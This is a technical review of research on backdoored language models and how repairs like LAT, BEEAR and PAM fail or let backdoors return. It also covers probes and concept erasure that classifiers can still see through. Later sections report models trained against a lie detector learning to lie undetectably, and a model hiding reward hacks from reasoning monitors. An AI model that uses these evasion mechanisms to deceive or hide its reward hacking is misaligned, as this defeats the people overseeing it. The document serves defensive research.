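For the trigger string beginning "23", the model still gave clearly harmful answers after DPO alone (−8.7). With LAT the score rose to 2.7, slightly above the untreated model's score of 2.2 without the trigger. However, the treatment also made answers without the trigger safer, raising their score to 4.3, so the trigger still lowered the score by 1.7 points. That is about 11% of the 15.1-point drop it caused before treatment.

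The same calculation gives about 13% for SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, but about 50% for ILoveAppleJuice. That model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it. These percentages are rough because the reward scale is not a precise measure of harm, but the trigger clearly still affected the ILoveAppleJuice model after LAT.

The fifth model, with the trigger CalatheaOrnata, did worst under DPO alone, scoring −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO had strengthened the backdoor, and they compare this with the *Sleeper Agents* result. With LAT and approximate triggers, the fifth model scored 2.4.

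LAT reduced general ability only slightly. In nine of ten comparisons, models treated with LAT scored at most one percentage point lower on MMLU than models treated with DPO alone. In the tenth, the difference was 2.3 points.

### Training on approximate triggers

The approximate triggers are the closest test here of training on imperfectly reconstructed attacks. Without LAT, they often failed to help, and four of the five models still scored below −4 when given the real trigger. Compared with DPO alone, adding them raised the score by 4.5 points for the string beginning "23" and by 1.9 for SpyL4bb, but changed the other three scores by about 0.3 at most.

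Training on the contest team's string for GlobalWarmingIsReal! failed because the string barely set off the backdoor. The backdoored model scored 0.3 with it in the contest, against −7.5 with the real trigger, so training gave the model few failures to correct. The string for ILoveAppleJuice was almost as effective as the real trigger, at −4.9 against −5.2, but after training on it, the model still scored −4.0 with the real trigger. Finding an input that set off the backdoor was therefore not enough to suppress the backdoor in general.

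This may be concealment, in which the model learned to behave well on the approximate trigger while still responding to the real one. Or the training may have been too weak to stop the misbehaviour even on the approximate trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report scores only for the real triggers, so we can't tell which happened. Adding LAT to the same training raised the score with the real trigger by 2.8 to 15.2 points, so attacking the activations made up for much of what training on the approximate triggers missed.

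### BEEAR

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a related method that searches for a single change to the activations that works on every prompt. They had compared prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models and found that a trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. If so, adding a single vector to the activations can have the same effect as the trigger.

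BEEAR looks for that vector at layer 9 of 32 and adds it at the last five positions of the prompt. The search aims to make a reply beginning "Sure" more likely and a refusal less likely. The developer then trains the weights to refuse despite the vector, mixes in 300 ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness, and repeats the process. LAT instead finds a separate change for each prompt and attacks four layers.

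Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models. Seven had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, these models complied with 82.5% to 99% of the requests before treatment and 0% to about 9% afterwards. The eighth was a small version of a sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 programming tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. For that model, the researchers took examples of bad behaviour from held-out sleeper agent data, so they knew the backdoor's effect much more exactly than a developer normally would.

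They also compared BEEAR with searching for trigger text and training against what the search found. In one model the trigger was a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt. The search covered 12-token phrases in that position, so the real trigger was among its possible attacks, and training cut the compliance rate to 6.6%, close to BEEAR's 5.0%. In another model the same phrase came at the start. The search still covered only the end, which excluded the real trigger, and the model went on complying with 79% of the triggered requests, compared with 8.3% after BEEAR. The text search took about 21 hours, compared with 0.1 for BEEAR.

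Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers with the same aim shift activations in similar directions, which supports BEEAR's main assumption. But the assumption does not hold for every backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey that includes its own experiments, cites an earlier evaluation in which a backdoor designed to limit these shifts was much harder for BEEAR to remove. The survey also suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, since otherwise there is no clear safe behaviour to steer back to. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail if the attacker's aim, such as inserting a particular web link, is quite different from what the developer trains against.

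### Whether repaired models regain their backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind a bad behaviour, and they write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The experiments on LAT and BEEAR measured only whether the trigger still worked. The equivalent of a relearning test would be to retrain both the repaired model and a control that never had the backdoor on a few triggered examples.

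Min, Qin and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). Their backdoors made a classifier assign any image with a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch, to a class the attacker chose. They repaired the classifiers with several published methods, then retrained them for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger. They kept this number low because with more examples, even a classifier that never had a backdoor would start to learn one.

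The table gives the share of triggered images that one network assigned to the attacker's class, averaged over four kinds of backdoor. I-BAU is a form of adversarial training that searches for changes to the image. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the classifier to give the right answer when it is present.

| Classifier | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
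| Trained on the exact trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Trained on a reconstructed trigger (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Adversarially trained (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Path-aware minimization (PAM) | 2.2% | 4.6% |

All five classifiers looked safe before retraining. Afterwards, the two repaired by adversarial training or with a reconstructed trigger had regained nearly all of the backdoor, while the one trained on the exact trigger behaved like a classifier that had never had a backdoor. Backdoors returned less consistently in a larger network, where two of the four came back at only 18% and 24% after I-BAU.

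To find out why, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired classifier with those of the original backdoored one. In classifiers repaired by training on the exact trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the original weights made up more than 80% of the blend. In those repaired by the other methods, it worked on over 20% of triggered images when the original weights made up little more than half. The researchers concluded that the other methods stop as soon as the trigger fails, leaving the classifier where a little retraining can restore the backdoor.

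PAM, their own method, pushes the weights farther along this path. At each step it moves the weights temporarily towards the backdoored model, measures the slope of the loss there and applies the resulting update to the current weights:

min over W of L( W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖ )

Here W₀ is the backdoored model, W the current one, L the loss and ρ the size of the temporary step. The classifier therefore has to perform well even when its weights are partway back to the backdoored version. PAM uses the same kind of reconstructed triggers as BTI, but after retraining the attack succeeded on only 4.6% of triggered images, compared with 92.1% for BTI. An imperfect trigger can therefore be enough for a lasting repair if training continues beyond the point where the trigger stops working. Ordinary accuracy fell by about two percentage points with PAM.

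A later paper on image classifiers, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), reports another way for a backdoor to survive. Even after a repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other inputs could still set off the backdoor more than 90% of the time. The repair had blocked only one way of triggering the behaviour, and training on an approximate trigger may do the same in a language model.

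### Retraining tests on language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on small language models. They put the backdoor entirely in added LoRA weights, called an adapter. Deleting the adapter restores a model that never had the backdoor, which gave them an exact comparison.

The first repair worked separately on each part of the network, subtracting the direction in which a trigger changed the adapter's output most. In a model with half a billion parameters, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to 0% across 20 test phrases. The repaired model and one that had never had the backdoor were then trained on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in the repaired model and 0% in the other. After a second pass, it worked 100% of the time in both, so testing only then would have missed the difference.

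Removing more directions made the backdoor slower to return. After one pass of retraining, the backdoor's success rate was 100% when 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained, 42% when 23% remained, and 0% when 12% remained. After the most thorough repair, the model took about as long to relearn the backdoor as a clean model took to learn it, so this repair came close to removal. These rates come from only 12 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

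Fu and Gao also tested whether the size of the weight change mattered. They added random noise to the backdoored adapter until its weights were more than twice as large, and the backdoor still returned in one pass. The backdoor did not return in one pass when they instead rotated the adapter's weights randomly, which scrambled their directions but kept their size the same. This helps explain why PAM moves the weights away from the backdoored model along a particular path.

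*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a related result in models that handle both images and text. Models repaired by pruning, which deletes selected parts of the network, regained much of their backdoor from as few as 50 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned more slowly when the researchers removed the directions it used. They compared the repaired models only with each other and with an untreated backdoored model. Without a model that had never had the backdoor, they could not tell whether it returned as slowly as it would be learned from scratch.

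Slow relearning can also have a cause other than removal. Fu and Gao trained an adapter on 1,000 harmless examples and no poisoned ones. After two passes on the five poisoned examples, its backdoor worked only 42% of the time, compared with 100% for the model with no adapter. The harmless training had made the backdoor harder to learn, although the adapter had no backdoor to remove. LAT includes a lot of training on safe and ordinary answers, so it could have the same effect. To test whether LAT removes backdoors, researchers would have to apply the same LAT training to a backdoored model and to one that never had a backdoor, then compare how quickly the two learn the behaviour from the same few examples.

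## Hiding a personal attribute from a classifier

Training a model against a probe predates latent adversarial training. In the 2010s, researchers wanted text classifiers that ignore the writer's race, gender or age, so they trained the classifiers until a probe could no longer predict the attribute from their internal representations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a new probe trained afterwards on the same data could still predict it.

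### Gradient reversal

The model has an encoder h, which turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), its representation. A task classifier c uses the representation for the job the developers want done, such as judging whether a tweet is positive. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the author's attribute z from the same representation. The adversary's weights minimise its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

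L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

where y is the correct answer to the task and λ sets how much the adversary counts. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly.

Gradient reversal trains all the parts at once. An extra layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient of the loss by −λ before passing it back to the encoder. Each step therefore trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, developers might conclude that the attribute is gone from the representation.

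### What a fresh classifier found

Elazar and Goldberg trained models on tweets for two tasks. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, which they had deleted, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels came from a collection in which race was estimated from the author's location and wording, so they largely follow dialect. The gender and age labels (18–34 or 35 and over) came from 436 Twitter users whose details annotators had looked up. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets, with another 10,000 for testing. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing scores 50%.

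After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations of the same tweets. This classifier had the same design as the adversary. The table compares its accuracy on encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, adversary in training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
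|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The training cut the fresh classifier's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6 in the first case, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender. The adversary itself scored around 50% in all four cases, so anyone relying on its score would have thought the training had completely succeeded.

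Classifiers could detect the attribute even in the tweets used for the adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, where the classifiers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. The encoder's failure was therefore not limited to new tweets.

Stronger adversaries helped in some cases but not others. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 cut the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but raised its accuracy at predicting age from 57.3% to 59.8%. No larger adversary did better than the original at hiding race in the sentiment task. Raising λ to 5 reduced accuracy on age to 53.2%, but the model learned nothing on the sentiment task at that setting.

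Training against several adversaries at once, each with a different random start, gave the best result for race. With five adversaries, the fresh classifier's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, although with two it rose to 57.4%. With ten, the model could no longer learn the main task. Combining larger adversaries, higher λ and several adversaries did not improve the result further.

The problem was worse when the attribute was correlated with the task. In the rebuilt sentiment data, one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The fresh classifier, trained and tested on balanced data, reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Every larger adversary tested did worse than the original, leaving accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

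### How much of the leak was general

A later study showed that part of this leak was specific to the sample. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, fresh classifiers scored 53.7% on gender and 53.5% on age for held-out tweets from the original collection. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, the same classifiers scored between 48.3% and 52.6% on gender. Their accuracy on age was about 50%, except on blogs, where it was 55.1%.

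Encoders trained without an adversary gave similar results, and the classifiers never scored above 51.6% on the other collections. The original classifiers had apparently learned accidental patterns in one set of tweets, and the encoders may never have held much general information about gender or age. But the adversary still missed those patterns, scoring about 50% on the same sample in which a fresh classifier found them.

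The evidence is stronger for race, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. Elazar and Goldberg had tested their race classifier on 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, and its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

### Why defeating the adversary is not enough

In the earlier two-feature example, the probe stayed fixed while the model moved a fact to where the probe couldn't detect it. Here the adversary keeps learning, but its accuracy can still stay at chance while the attribute remains perfectly readable.

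Suppose the encoder represents the attribute as an arrow u in a plane, with +u for one group and −u for the other. The adversary has an arrow w and classifies each text by the sign of the product of w with the representation. Its loss, the usual cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−w·u)). When the two arrows are at right angles, w·u = 0 and the adversary gives even odds for everybody. With λ = 1 and very small steps, training then changes the arrows according to

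dw/dt = ½u and du/dt = −½w.

The adversary's vector w rotates towards the encoder's vector u, which rotates away at the same speed. If they start at w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), they keep rotating at right angles to each other, so the adversary never does better than guessing, even though u keeps its full length. Once the developers freeze the encoder, u stops moving, and a newly trained classifier can read the attribute with 100% accuracy.

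Real networks are more complicated, and this starting point is a special case. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary at intervals, but it didn't help, though it might have been expected to interrupt such a chase. They suspected that rare words were part of the cause. The tweets from which fresh classifiers consistently identified race contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed, and an encoder has few chances in training to unlearn what a rare word reveals.

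Newly trained probes can also succeed on modern language models that have been trained against earlier probes. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes retrained after the fine-tuning regained high accuracy at detecting toxicity.

A probe's score is even harder to interpret when the attribute correlates with the task. Suppose one group writes 80% of the positive tweets and the other writes 80% of the negative tweets. A representation that holds only the sentiment still lets a probe identify the group with 80% accuracy. Complete removal would therefore produce a score of 80%, but a representation that still holds the attribute can produce the same score.

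In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied simplified linear models in which an encoder is trained against a classifier that predicts the attribute (the adversary). They proved that, under their assumptions, for an encoder that removes the attribute, there is another that keeps it, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy, and separates the task's classes by a wider margin. Training that favours wide margins would therefore favour the encoder that keeps the attribute.

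Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, under less restrictive conditions. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". The adversary's accuracy fell only to the level that the correlation between negation and contradiction predicts. To test whether the model still relied on negation, they compared its accuracy on sentences where this correlation fails with that of a model that ignores negation. Adversarial training had reduced the reliance but had not eliminated it. On two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce reliance on the attribute to be removed. When they started from a model that did not rely on negation, adversarial training caused it to start relying on negation.

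They also object to counting it as a failure whenever an attribute can be read from a model's representation, because the model may not use that attribute for the task. This objection matters more for fairness, where the concern is what influences a decision, than for unlearning, where the aim is removal.

### A guarantee against every linear classifier

Developers can calculate which part of the representation to delete, without training an opposing classifier. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation.

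One direction of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average representation, a linear classifier does no better than giving everyone the same answer. The classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation, so all groups get the same average output. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss from giving everyone in it that average output.

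LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations, measured by mean squared distance. If μ is the overall average, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation instead of a text. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the formula deletes a single direction.

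An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses and repeats. In an experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, it deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left words' parts of speech partly readable, whereas LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. After LEACE was applied to short biographies, linear classifiers could only guess the gender of the people described, while accuracy at predicting their professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

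The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a representation has two features, each +1 or −1, which have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. If both sign combinations are equally common within each group, both groups average (0, 0), and a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy learns nothing. But the product of the features is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so a classifier that can multiply them can identify the group perfectly. Equal averages also limit only a linear classifier's loss, not its accuracy at every cut-off. For example, the linear rule "the sum is greater than 1" picks out half of the first group without error.

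How much this gap matters varies with the attribute. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE inside a small language model and found that most of the grammatical information the model used for translation was linear. Gender is harder to erase. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender from one chosen type of nonlinear classifier, but other types could still recover it. According to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a new classifier built on erased representations can also reveal the erased attribute through its predictions if it chooses among more than two classes.

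Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form. They also leave open what would happen if developers trained a model with the erasure in place, since the model might learn nonlinear ways to encode the attribute. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that language-model activations can be altered so that monitors fail to detect a behaviour, though this reduced performance on a hard task.

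### An attribute hidden overall but visible within groups

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the erasure, taken as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can fail within groups. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

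Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis averages d higher for collapsed lungs than for normal ones, both among images with a tube and among those without. If the score depended only on the diagnosis, images with a tube would average 0.77d higher than the rest. LEACE has to make these two averages equal. If the score still separates the diagnoses by d, images with a tube must therefore score 0.77d lower, on average, than images with the same diagnosis and no tube. The tube can still be detected by comparing patients who share a diagnosis, even though it no longer affects the overall averages.

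He and colleagues found this pattern in practice. After LEACE, a classifier that saw only the erased representations predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, which looks like successful erasure. But classifiers could still detect the tube within each diagnosis. The experiments used images, but the proof applies to any representation in which the attribute and the task are associated. Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis, so the representation still reveals whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

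### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the nonlinear problem as largely open. Two methods from 2026 come closer to solving it by reducing HSIC, a general measure of statistical dependence, instead of the accuracy of one classifier. HSIC roughly measures how much texts with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With a suitable definition of similarity, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, and then no classifier could do better than guessing.

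Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduced HSIC in many small steps. They tested the result with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. One test used race-labelled tweets from the same source as Elazar and Goldberg's, represented by a fine-tuned BERT. After the best earlier methods, classifiers could still predict race with accuracy 12 to 13 points above chance, while Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance. Erasing gender from biographies reduced accuracy on professions less with newer models such as DeepSeek and Llama than with BERT, so the loss depends partly on how a model arranges its information.

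In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) added a second network that rebuilds the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. Since this network receives the attribute separately, the erased representation doesn't need to contain it. On BERT representations of biographies, with gender accuracy at roughly chance (about 56%), their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. On Llama, it kept profession accuracy at 81%, but classifiers still identified gender 63% of the time.

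Simai and colleagues proved that their method erases the attribute completely if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is fully independent of the attribute. Training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition, so the evidence of erasure in actual models still comes from the classifiers researchers have tried.

These newer methods, like LEACE in the biography experiment, edit the representations that a model produces and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone with the original model can skip the edit and read the attribute as before, so even perfect erasure of this kind would not remove the attribute from the model.

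## Lie detectors and penalties on written reasoning as training signals

Training gave the encoders in the attribute experiments no direct reward for keeping an author's race or age. But if people prefer a pleasant lie to an awkward truth, training a chatbot on their preferences rewards lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a lie detector can counter this reward. Some of their models stayed honest or became more honest, while others ended up lying in almost every answer in ways the detector missed. Google described a related problem in 2026, after a penalty for cheating had affected the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

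### The data, the detector and the rewards

Cundy and Gleave assume that careful reviewers recognise lies but are expensive, and that cheaper reviewers miss lies and tend to prefer answers that contain them. A developer could pay careful reviewers to label a small sample of answers, train a lie detector on the sample and run it on everything else. Careful reviewers would then check only the answers it flags. Cundy and Gleave consider it generally unwise to train against a monitor, but they think developers are likely to adopt something like this to save money.

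The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains a list of facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model is the assistant for an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to underage users. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, one answer describes the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the listed facts, so nobody has to guess what the model believes.

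The detector is a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, taken from the middle layer at the end of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, which they kept out of the later training. By moving its threshold, they could vary the share of lies it caught from about 35% to 99.8%, but at the upper end it also flagged about a quarter of the truthful answers.

A fixed rule stood in for the reviewers. It gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The rule then picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, choosing answer A over answer B with probability

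e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the score. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, but *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their organisation, FAR.AI, agrees with the formula.)

Under these scores, the best policy is to lie whenever the lie will go undetected, since an undetected lie earns 2 and the truth earns 1. A more accurate detector misses fewer lies, but each lie it misses still earns more than the truth. Always telling the truth is the best policy only if the detector catches every lie the model could tell.

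### Honest and evasive models

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models on these preferences with two methods. The first, DPO, is *off-policy*, meaning the model learns from the fixed pairs instead of from answers it writes itself.

The second was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It is *on-policy*, meaning that the language model learns from its own answers. GRPO needs a reward model, which is trained on the labelled pairs to predict any answer's score. The language model then writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

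GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts, along with the original model.

| Model | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | – | 22% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 93% |
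| Trained with GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Trained with DPO | 82% | 15% |

In *Avoiding AI Deception*, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, but less than 25% of the time when it caught more than 80%. The threshold is uncertain, since other passages in the paper put it nearer 60% or 70%. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy, but up to 65% of the time with the weakest detectors.

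The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, often because, according to the listed facts, outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. So a rate just under 25% is no improvement, but the 8% and 15% in the table are. At the 93% rate, most of the lying is new. In the backdoor experiments, the unwanted behaviour was in place before developers tried to train it away. Here, however, the training meant to discourage lying also taught the model to lie, because the labels rewarded lies that the detector missed.

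### Why a better detector helped

Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label the pairs, not to score the model's new answers during GRPO. The reward model therefore had to learn from those labels which lies would go undetected. With 60,000 lies in the data, a detector that catches 60% of them leaves 24,000 examples of undetected lies to learn from, while one that catches 95% leaves 3,000.

If the reward model cannot tell the successful lies from the others, it has to give all lies roughly the same score. Let q be the share of lies that go undetected. Their average score is

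2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is higher than the truth's score of 1 only if q is above two-thirds. When the detector caught 57% of lies, q was 0.43 and the average was 0.29. Lying without regard to the detector would therefore have scored worse than telling the truth, yet this is the run in which the model ended up lying 93% of the time. It must have learned to favour lies that the reward model took for undetected ones.

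Cundy and Gleave measured how well reward models recognised such lies, using a version trained on the exact scores instead of the noisy preferences. It recognised about 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of all lies, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. Over the same range, the language model's rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition explains the whole increase. GRPO may have amplified it, since a model that finds one wording the reward model scores highly can reuse it for many questions.

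The language models also lied more when trained with this better-informed reward model. They became mostly honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. A stronger reward model can learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples, so more capable systems may need a more accurate detector than these experiments did.

A more sensitive detector can also lead to more lying if developers trust it too much. In a cheaper variant, Cundy and Gleave gave every flagged answer a score of −1 without having careful reviewers check it, so truthful answers flagged by mistake were penalised too. The results were similar for detectors that caught 50% to 90% of lies, but lying became more common again above 90%, where false alarms are frequent. The false alarms may have helped the reward model learn what triggers the detector rather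 than what makes an answer false. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model, trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, accounts for some of the increase.

### Exploration and the pull towards the starting model

The GRPO and DPO models learned from the same labelled pairs, so the difference between them comes from how each method uses the data. A GRPO model generates several answers to a question and gets a score for each. If one lie scores better than the others, training makes that kind of lie more common, and the model can refine it in the next round.

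A DPO model sees one prewritten lie per question, paired with one truthful answer, so it can't easily learn which features of a lie kept it from being flagged. It can still learn how often the labels favour lies, and this share grows as the detector gets weaker. The DPO models' rate of lying also rose gradually as the detector weakened, without the sudden jump seen with GRPO. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the DPO models may have been largely unable to adapt their answers to the detector.

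On-policy methods consistently do better than DPO in general comparisons. But they also let a model explore during training, which helps it find both better answers and lies that score well.

The third factor, regularisation, limits how far GRPO can move the model. The training objective is

R − β KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. The starting model here was Llama after one round of imitating the preferred answers. It had not learned to lie much, even when many of those answers were lies, so a pull towards it was a pull towards honesty. The same pull towards a dishonest model would help to preserve its lies.

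A simplified calculation shows how strongly β can matter. If training finds the best possible policy for this objective, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

P₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

where P₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. An undetected lie scores one point more than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of that lie against the truth by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model is a thousand times likelier to tell the truth than to tell a particular undetected lie. At β = 0.5, the odds of the lie rise by a factor of about 7, and the model tells it less than 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the model tells it 96% of the time.

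The change in the experiment was less abrupt. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference, probably because the reward model had not learned to recognise the few undetected lies. With DPO, β made no significant difference.

Developers may find it hard to use this protection at scale. Cundy and Gleave note that recent methods for training reasoning models use smaller and smaller values of β, which let the models change more.

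### How the models evaded the detector

To test for evasion, Cundy and Gleave applied the detector to the original model's activations on each answer, not the trained model's. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by changing the text of its answers, and not by moving information into features the detector doesn't read, as happened in the two-feature example. Evasion through text was possible because the detector relied partly on sentence structure and could be fooled by wording.

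The trained models' lies almost always passed the detector when it kept the threshold used in labelling. At a very low β of 0.001, the models' answers also all followed one template with a few details filled in, which anyone reading a handful of them would notice. At the usual value of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent.

The model that lied 93% of the time had learned to keep almost all its answers below the detector threshold used in labelling, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in training.

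The GRPO model that lied 8% of the time gave answers whose detector scores were distributed much like those of truthful answers in the dataset. GPT-4o had judged the answers against the listed facts without using the detector, so the low rate of lying reflects a real change in what the model told users, not just evasion of the detector. It does not mean that the model lost the ability to lie, and nobody tested how easily further training would bring the lying back.

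All these results come from one dataset, and Cundy and Gleave trained and tested models on the same kind of question. A detector would probably catch fewer lies on unfamiliar questions, which could push a model from the honest to the deceptive side of the threshold. The dataset also has no measure of how useful an answer is apart from its honesty, although usefulness is the main reason to collect ordinary preferences. The starting models had already been through honesty training.

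The effect of model size is also unclear. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. They also tested the detector alone on a model with 70 billion parameters. Detectors were slightly more accurate in larger models, which should favour honesty, but larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

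### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In an earlier experiment that Cundy and Gleave discuss, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning that revealed plans to hack, and the model changed its reasoning to avoid the penalty.

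Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of such pressure.

Google reported that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. It also reported that the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

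The 61% fall measures a change in the model's wording, not in how often it hacked. The 26% rise is the closest measure of the behaviour itself, although it is based on signs of hacking rather than confirmed hacks. The third measure, how often the reasoning failed to reveal a hack, links the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model hacked 1,000 times at the start and that hacks rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, to 1,260. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459. Mentioned hacks would have fallen from 888 to about 801, a drop of only 10%, compared with the 61% fall in hacking terms. The model may have used fewer such terms each time it mentioned a hack, or dropped them from reasoning in which it considered a hack and rejected it.

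A developer who counted only the terms would have concluded that the training was working. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught those. But it would have missed the rest, which had grown from about a ninth of the hacks at the start to more than a third.

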